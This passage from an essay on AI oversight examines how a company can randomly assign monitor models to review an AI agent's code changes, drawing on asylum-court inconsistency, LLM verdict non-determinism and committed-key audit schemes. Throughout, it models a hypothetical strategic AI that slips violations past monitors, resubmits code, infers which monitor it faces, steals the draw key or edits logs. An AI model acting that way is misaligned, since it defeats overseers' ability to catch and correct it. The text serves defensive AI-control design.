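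Random assignment matters much more in US immigration courts, where judges decide whether people who fear persecution may stay in the country. Each court assigns nearly all its cases without regard to their merits, so its judges should receive similar mixes of cases. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. In New York, judges' grant rates for Albanian applicants ranged from 5% to 96%.

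Later work found similar gaps. *Asylum* (2016), by the US Government Accountability Office, estimates that a typical applicant's chance of asylum varied by 47 percentage points between judges, or by 57 if the applicant first asked for asylum in court. The estimates adjust for characteristics of judges and applicants, but the office had no data on the merits of each claim. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research project that collects court records, gives grant rates from 4.8% to 97.1% for judges in San Francisco.

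We can't infer from such gaps how often two judges would disagree about the same case. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree about every case or about none, as Fischman points out in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*. If two judges would grant shares *a* and *b* of the same cases, they would disagree on at least |*a* − *b*| of them and at most the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*. For Chinese asylum cases in New York in 2003, Fischman calculates that two randomly chosen judges would disagree between 26.6% and 51.7% of the time. Courts can't easily narrow this range because each case normally goes to one judge, but an overseer can run A and B on the same outputs and count the disagreements.

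Norris's *Judicial Errors* (2017) studies a Canadian court where two judges consider a refugee appeal in turn. Judges with the same approval rate would disagree on 13% of claimants, and a similarly strict colleague would reject 58% of the claims that an average judge approves. Norris finds some evidence that these disagreements come from random error in assessing cases, not different views of the law. If so, much of the inconsistency would remain even if one judge heard every appeal.

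Consistent decisions can also be wrong. In one of Fischman's examples, two judges make the same wrong decision in every case, and adding a third who is always right makes the court less consistent but more accurate. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted asylum in 5.5% of cases in June 2026. Two judges with that grant rate can disagree about at most 11% of cases, whether or not their denials are right. The software company could make its verdicts more consistent by always using B, but a strategic AI would then commit violation 1 and get past B 70% of the time.

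### Whether a lottery is fair

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues object to the asylum lottery because people want "like cases to come out alike". On this view, the result should depend on shared standards, not on which judge a clerk picks. Consistency also lets people plan, because they can predict a decision without knowing who will make it.

Some philosophers see more merit in lotteries. Suppose two screening models are equally accurate, but each rejects one qualified job applicant whom the other accepts. If ten employers all use the first model, the applicant it rejects gets no interviews. If each employer picks a model by coin toss, that applicant's chance of ten rejections falls to 1 in 1,024. The other applicant loses some interviews, and the average number of mistakes stays the same. On this account, a single arbitrary rejection doesn't in itself wrong anyone, but a fixed rule shared by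 many employers can shut the same person out everywhere.

Defenders of this view also answer the demand that like cases be treated alike. They argue that two applicants are alike only relative to some purpose, such as doing the job well. A model that accepts one of two like applicants and rejects the other is therefore less accurate than it could be, but every available model makes some mistakes of this kind.

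In *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017) studied choosing a classifier at random for each decision. They showed that a random mixture of fair classifiers is fair by several common measures, and that even unfair classifiers can produce a fair mixture. For example, one monitor might wrongly flag 8% of acceptable outputs in French and 2% in English, while another does the reverse. Tossing a fair coin to choose the monitor for each output would result in wrongly flagging an average of 5% of acceptable outputs in each language.

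A lottery is easiest to justify when the options are about equally good and nobody knows which is right in a particular case. That is true of the two screening models, and probably of many borderline code changes. It isn't true of judges who grant 5% and 88% of similar claims. If most claims have a right answer, at least one of those judges must be making many mistakes. A lottery can spread the mistakes around, but it would be better for the court to reduce them.

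The public may not accept a lottery even where the philosophical case for it is good. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) surveyed 357 online workers about equally good models that give different answers. Participants disliked picking one model arbitrarily or choosing between models at random, and preferred a human decision-maker. The asylum figures suggest that using a human wouldn't necessarily make decisions more consistent. The survey doesn't settle what is fair, but an overseer who flags customers' work at random should expect complaints.

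### Who is wronged when a monitor flags an output

An asylum applicant bears the result of the judge's decision. With an AI's output, it's less clear who has grounds for complaint.

The user who asked for the work usually has the strongest claim. At the software company, a false alarm might delay a team by a few hours, which is annoying but hardly unjust. A flag that blocked urgent medical information or closed someone's account would be much more serious. A user who relied on published rules could also object that the overseer broke a promise, whichever monitor raised the flag.

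The AI's developer might lose business if a customer compares agents by how often monitors flag them. But luck mostly averages out over many outputs. If a developer submits 1,000 different borderline outputs that A always flags and B never does, the share flagged will usually be within 3 percentage points of 42%. A developer would have more reason to complain about monitors biased against its outputs than about the random assignment.

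Sometimes a false alarm wrongs nobody. If an agent tries out code overnight and no one is waiting for it, the alarm just wastes an engineer's time in the morning.

Whether random assignment seems fair therefore depends largely on what happens after a monitor flags an output. Random tax audits seem fair to many people because the same law decides what everyone owes, whether or not they are audited. Assigning monitors at random is similarly easy to defend if a flag only leads to a closer look. If the flag itself decides whether a user gets the work, random assignment looks more like the asylum lottery, where an applicant's chances depend on which judge hears the case.

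### Remedies and what they give back to a strategic AI

If the company gave every monitor the same false-positive rate, no team would prefer one for its lower rate, but the monitors would still disagree about individual changes. A and B both have a rate of 5%, and they would disagree about roughly 376 of each day's 3,960 acceptable changes. Norris found the same problem among judges with equal approval rates.

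Equalizing the false-positive rates can also lower detection. Suppose B had a higher false-positive rate than A, and the company raised B's threshold to match. If B's detection rates fell from 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.6, the best draw would guarantee a detection rate of 0.45 instead of 0.55.

An overseer could also draw only from monitors above a set quality, excluding those with many false alarms or verdicts that vary from run to run. Similarly, a 1988 reform in Canada that made it harder to appoint unqualified judges made judging more consistent. Judges there also became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year.

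Requiring monitors to meet a minimum average detection rate would be riskier. In the earlier example with three violations, monitor C's average detection rate was only 27%, compared with about 40% for A and B. A minimum of 30% would exclude C and cut the guaranteed detection rate from 34% to 15%, because only C was good at catching violation 3. A small pool also leaves less room for caps that limit favouritism.

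*Fixed second review.* The company could have the same senior engineers apply one standard to every flag before it takes effect. If they always clear the borderline output, both teams get their code, though one waits longer. But if they would uphold the flag, the two copies still get different results 49% of the time, because nobody reviews the copy that B passed.

Second review also gives a strategic AI a predictable weakness to exploit. Suppose the engineers confirm 90% of flagged cases of violation 1 but only 60% of flagged cases of violation 2. With the 5/12 draw, the company stops only 0.6 × 0.55 = 33% of violations if the AI chooses violation 2. Drawing A 23% of the time instead ensures that the company stops at least 40% whichever violation the AI chooses, but this is still well below the 55% it could stop if the engineers confirmed every flagged case. The engineers therefore need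 to be good at recognising every kind of violation that the monitors catch.

The review should automatically cover every flag, so that it doesn't favour users who know how to complain. Parker (2015) reports that some US immigration judges order deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, yet the appeals board reverses them no more often. Hausman, in *The failure of immigration appeals*, explains that the board rarely reviews harsh judges' orders against immigrants who had no lawyer at the start. In Hübert's model (*Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, 2019), a judge who dislikes reversals may favour the side with more resources, and appeals can let judges put less effort into getting cases right. Even with automatic review, human monitors might take less care if they expect somebody else to correct them.

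The company could also catch inconsistent passes by running the other monitor whenever the first one's suspicion score is close to its threshold. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) proposes something similar for classifiers, which abstain when models from the same learning process disagree too much. Here, an engineer would decide the cases where the two monitors disagree. If 10% of changes are borderline, this takes 400 extra monitor runs a day. The second check gives the AI little to exploit as long as it can't cancel the first monitor's flag.

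Repeated outputs could go to the same monitor, as immigration courts generally send a returning case to the judge who first heard it. The software company could do this by storing each verdict and reusing it for exact copies, which would also help it replay a decision later.

Reusing the first verdict for exact copies makes the company's monitoring stronger. Suppose monitor A always flags a certain violation and monitor B always passes it. If the company picks a monitor at random for each submission, the violation has a 58% chance of passing the first time and an 83% chance of passing at least once in two attempts. If the company reuses the first verdict, the chance stays at 58% however often the agent submits the same code.

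Similar outputs are harder to treat consistently than exact copies. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) examines ways to replace a random classifier with a fixed one by hashing, which turns each input into a number that determines the decision. Simple hashing gives exact copies the same decision but may give different decisions to two inputs that differ by one word. Locality-sensitive hashing usually gives similar inputs the same number and therefore the same decision.

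If the company assigned monitors this way, one verdict could reveal which monitor would read the next similar change. An AI that could switch between violations 1 and 2 without altering the code much would then know which monitor it faced, and the detection rate for later changes could fall from 55% to about 26%. The company could limit the damage by adding a secret key to the hash and changing the key daily, but similar changes submitted on different days could then get different verdicts again.

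## Reproducing decisions and measuring monitors

Suppose a security hole in the software company's product leads to a breach, and the faulty code change went in three weeks earlier without a flag. Investigators will want to know whether a monitor read the change, and which one. A team appealing a flag has a similar question, and so does an engineer trying to find out why false alarms doubled last Tuesday. An outside auditor may want to confirm that the company checks 20% of its changes, as it announced.

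Applying a fixed rule again shows whether it selected the faulty change for checking, but with a random draw, almost any explanation is plausible. The company leaves 80% of changes unchecked, so the draw could easily have skipped the faulty one, or somebody could have exempted it and blamed the draw. Even ten unchecked changes in a row from one team would happen by chance 11% of the time. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that any result a random process could have produced is consistent with its design. A dishonest official can therefore rerun the program until it gives the result they want.

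The draw is random, and a monitor may also give a different verdict when it reads the same change again. The company can make the draw exactly repeatable with a few lines of code, but making the monitor's verdicts repeatable is harder.

### Rerunning the monitor

A language model usually picks each word at random using probabilities it has calculated, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable word, so the same input should always give the same output, but often it doesn't. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced how often GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped between trials from 13.3% to 2.8%, while GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

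Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four AI judges compare each pair of answers ten times, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. So the instability is concentrated in close calls, which are probably also the verdicts people are most likely to appeal.

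The likely cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In standard arithmetic on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles requests in batches, and *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that its chips split up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Batch size varies with the server's load. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines calls this variation in load the main reason that nearly all hosted models give unrepeatable answers. The same code change could therefore get a different verdict depending on how many other requests the server was handling.

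These tiny differences rarely change a word, but one changed word can alter the text that follows. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal load. The first few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) typically matched, but after one token differed, the texts quickly diverged. This could easily affect a monitor that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

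Engineers can force the chips to add in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that does this in SGLang, a program that runs language models. In 50 trials with varying batch sizes, one prompt produced three or four different outputs in the normal mode but only one in the new mode. The new mode also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable at temperatures above zero. It slows SGLang by 34% on average.

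The slowdown can also affect requests that don't need to be repeatable. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a batch of 11 ordinary requests ran at 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, the whole batch slowed to 415. Their system generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in a fixed order and rolls back if the two versions differ. It recomputes only the requests that must be repeatable, so a company could reserve this step for its monitors. Zhao and colleagues instead pad each batch to a constant size, which made their system 15% to 324% faster than the fixed-order method.

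Some of these modes work only for certain models. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that models gave to possible next tokens. The repeatable mode of vLLM, another widely used program, matched every time on Llama 3.1 8B, but vLLM's and SGLang's modes both had mismatches on Gemma 3 4B. Qin and colleagues' own system, also called Vosti, which they designed alongside a computer-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. These tests are stricter than most overseers require, because a mismatch in the scores may not change the verdict.

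An overseer can use these methods only on models it runs itself, because it has to keep the weights, settings, software and hardware the same and can't do that with a model it rents. One older version of Gemini disappeared from the platform while Ayyagari's study was under way. The overseer should therefore store every verdict and the monitor's written reasons at the time. If someone disputes a flag later, the company can rerun the monitor 20 times, provided the model still exists. If the monitor flags the change 19 times, the original flag was typical of that monitor, but if it flags the change only twice, the team was unlucky to be flagged.

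### Replaying the draw

The program described earlier generated a new random number for each change. To make random choices repeatable, Kroll and colleagues recommend computing them all from one recorded starting value. The company can do this with a secret key:

1. Before work starts each day, the company generates a random 256-bit key and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. This can be as simple as the key's SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from the key. Nobody can work back from the hash to the key, and the company can't later produce a different key with the same hash.
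2. When the agent submits a change, the system gives it the next running number. It then feeds the key and this number into a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same result for the same inputs but looks random to anyone without the key. The system scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.
3. The company compares the result with the same cut-offs as before, 0.083 and 0.20, to send the change to A, to B or to nobody.
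4. Once the day's changes are final, the company reveals the key.
5. An investigator confirms that the key matches the published hash and recomputes the draw. If change 1,207 gives 0.131, for example, B should have read it, and the company has to explain any missing verdict.

The company should also publish the cut-offs in advance, since it could otherwise adjust them afterwards. It could still refuse to reveal the key it committed to. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish a refusal and assume the worst about whatever is missing.

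Zhu and colleagues also base the draw on a running number that never repeats, because a draw based only on what has happened so far comes out the same whenever the same history recurs.

Someone at the company could still cheat by trying several keys before publishing the commitment. They would have to try about nine keys on average to leave the first ten changes of the day unchecked. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a solution for airport security, where officials choose which travellers to search. In the morning, the officials commit to a secret number and then roll dice in public. The day's key is the sum of the secret number and the dice roll. The officials can't choose the key because they don't control the dice, and travellers can't predict it because they don't know the secret number. At the end of the day, the officials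 reveal the secret number so travellers can check their own results.

A company could still cheat by changing the order of its outputs. Kroll and colleagues note that someone who knows the upcoming draws can "shop" for a good one by choosing which case comes next. The system that numbers the changes should therefore have no access to the key.

Election officials in Colorado also roll dice in public, to produce a 20-digit number that determines which paper ballots they compare with the machine count. The number doesn't need to be secret because nobody can alter the ballots once the dice are rolled. An overseer that checks outputs only afterward could likewise roll the dice at the end of the day. This is the simplest arrangement and probably the most convincing to outsiders, but it doesn't suit a company that wants to read each change before it enters the product, unless the company can wait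 until evening.

### The key as a new secret

Whoever holds the key can compute the whole day's draws in advance. Zhu and colleagues write that "keying relocates the secret, it does not remove one". An agent that got the key at noon would know which roughly 1,600 of the afternoon's 2,000 changes would go unchecked. Drawing a new random number for each change avoids this risk, because the draw happens only after the agent has submitted the change.

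An overseer that worries only about its AI should therefore probably draw new numbers and log them. The key is useful when the overseer also has to convince outsiders that it didn't cheat.

The company can get most of both benefits by adding a public random number that appears only after the agent submits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes random numbers every few minutes, and Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing such a number with a secret one the company has committed to. If each draw uses the first number published after the submission, a thief with the key learns the draw only when it's too late to alter the change. The company can't choose the result either, as long as it can't falsify the time of submission. Kroll and colleagues mention that some people distrust this source because of the National Security Agency's influence on the institute's past standards,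 but someone who controlled the source would still need the company's key to predict a draw. The wait is too long for actions that need approval within seconds, so for those the company would have to rely on guarding the key and changing it often.

If the company does not want to reveal which monitor read every change, it could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the secret behind it. The proof could show an auditor that one disputed draw followed from the committed key while keeping the key secret.

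### What to log

An investigator can use the key to recompute the draw, but not to find out what happened afterwards. The company should log at least the following for every output, including unchecked ones.

| Entry | Use |
| --- | --- |
| Running number, time of submission and exact content | Shows that the monitor read the same version that went into the product |
| Probabilities in force and result of the draw | Lets an investigator recompute the assignment, and an analyst weight the results |
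| Any change to the assignment by hand, with the reason | Separates exemptions from luck |
| Monitor's model version, prompt, threshold, temperature and seed | Allows a rerun |
| Suspicion score, verdict and written reasons, or a refusal | Preserves the decision if a rerun is impossible |
| Engineer's decision on each flag | Separates catches from false alarms |

Intruders often delete or rewrite logs to hide what they did, so Kroll and colleagues describe sending sensitive logs to a separate system with restricted access. The company has to use a system that the monitored agent can't edit. It can also publish a commitment to each day's log, which would expose any later alteration.

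### What splitting the outputs costs

These logs also let the company measure its monitors, but splitting the work gives it less data on each one. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated rate and the true one. For a flag rate *f* and *n* outputs, it is

√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*).

If one monitor reads 1,000 outputs and flags 10% of them, the standard error of its flag rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.9 percentage points. If five monitors read 200 outputs each, the standard error is 2.1 points for each monitor. With 200 outputs per monitor, the company would usually fail to distinguish a monitor that flags 15% of outputs from one that flags 10%.

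The overall flag rate is as precise as before, because it still comes from 1,000 outputs. To measure each of the five monitors as precisely as the single one, the company needs 5,000 outputs, which takes little more than a day if it checks every change. Splitting the outputs is a bigger problem for a small organisation, or for one that wants separate figures for rare kinds of violation.

### Comparing monitors fairly

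In return, the company can compare the monitors fairly. If A always checked payment code and B always checked internal tools, B might flag more changes only because the tools contained more mistakes. Under a random draw, both monitors get the same mix of changes on average, so a lasting difference in their results comes from the monitors.

A higher flag rate could mean more violations caught or more false alarms, so the company should compare the flags that engineers confirm. Suppose it checks every change using the 5/12 draw, and the 40 daily violations are split evenly between kind 1 and kind 2.

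| Confirmed catches per 1,000 changes read | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violation 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Violation 2 | 1 | 4 |

The company can conclude that A is three times as likely as B to catch violation 1, even though nobody knows how many violations got through. It can't tell from these figures whether the detection rates are 0.9 and 0.3 or, say, 0.45 and 0.15, because the lower rates would produce the same figures if the AI committed twice as many violations. To learn the actual rates, the company has to plant violations or have someone carefully reread a random sample of the changes the monitors passed.

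After one day, A would have caught about seven or eight violations of kind 1 and B three or four, and the company couldn't rule out that the monitors were equally good. After 30 days, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 2.4 to 3.8.

Running both monitors on the same changes can give a more precise comparison. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference between their flag rates for the same number of runs. But the monitors then check only half as many different changes, so it makes sense to do this on a small random sample.

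### Estimating what another rule would have done

Random assignment can also show how a rule that nobody has tried would have performed. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski and colleagues used data from a 2021 workshop and the AAAI 2022 conference, which had both used capped random assignment. Reviewers had rated their own expertise on each paper. To estimate the average expertise under a different rule, the researchers weighted each review by

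probability of that assignment under the other rule / probability under the actual rule.

For example, if the actual rule gave a paper to a particular reviewer half the time, and the other rule would always have done so, that review counts twice.

The workshop had given equal weight to reviewers' bids and to how closely each paper matched their publications. The results suggest that giving the publication match 75% to 90% of the weight would have produced reviewers with noticeably more expertise. An organiser would normally need a separate experiment to learn this. However, self-rated expertise is only a rough guide to review quality, and an overseer with confirmed flags would have a better measure.

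The method can't directly estimate the results of assignments that had no chance of happening. Saveski and colleagues filled these gaps with the lowest and highest possible ratings to get a range for each rule. For the other ways of scoring matches at AAAI, this range was too wide to be useful, so they had to assume, for example, that similar matches lead to similar expertise. Xu and colleagues give these gaps as a reason to spread assignments over more reviewers than the cap alone requires.

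This is a reason for an overseer to give every monitor at least a small share of the draws, even one that the linear programme would leave out. A monitor with a 1% share would read 40 changes a day. If it flagged 10% of them, the standard error of its flag rate would be 4.7 percentage points after one day and 0.9 after a month.

The method also assumes that the outputs would have been the same under the other rule. This is reasonable for papers, which authors finish before anyone assigns reviewers, but not for a strategic AI. When violations are split evenly between the two kinds, A catches 55% of those it reads, so the weighted estimate for always using A is also 55%. If the company then switched to A, the AI would commit only violation 2, and the detection rate would fall to 20%.

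The company can still use the weighted estimates to predict false alarms, since honest work shouldn't depend much on which monitor checks it. To choose a rule against a strategic AI, it should instead estimate each monitor's detection rate for each kind of violation and put those rates into the linear programme. It has to keep updating these rates, because the AI may find new forms of a violation that a monitor misses.
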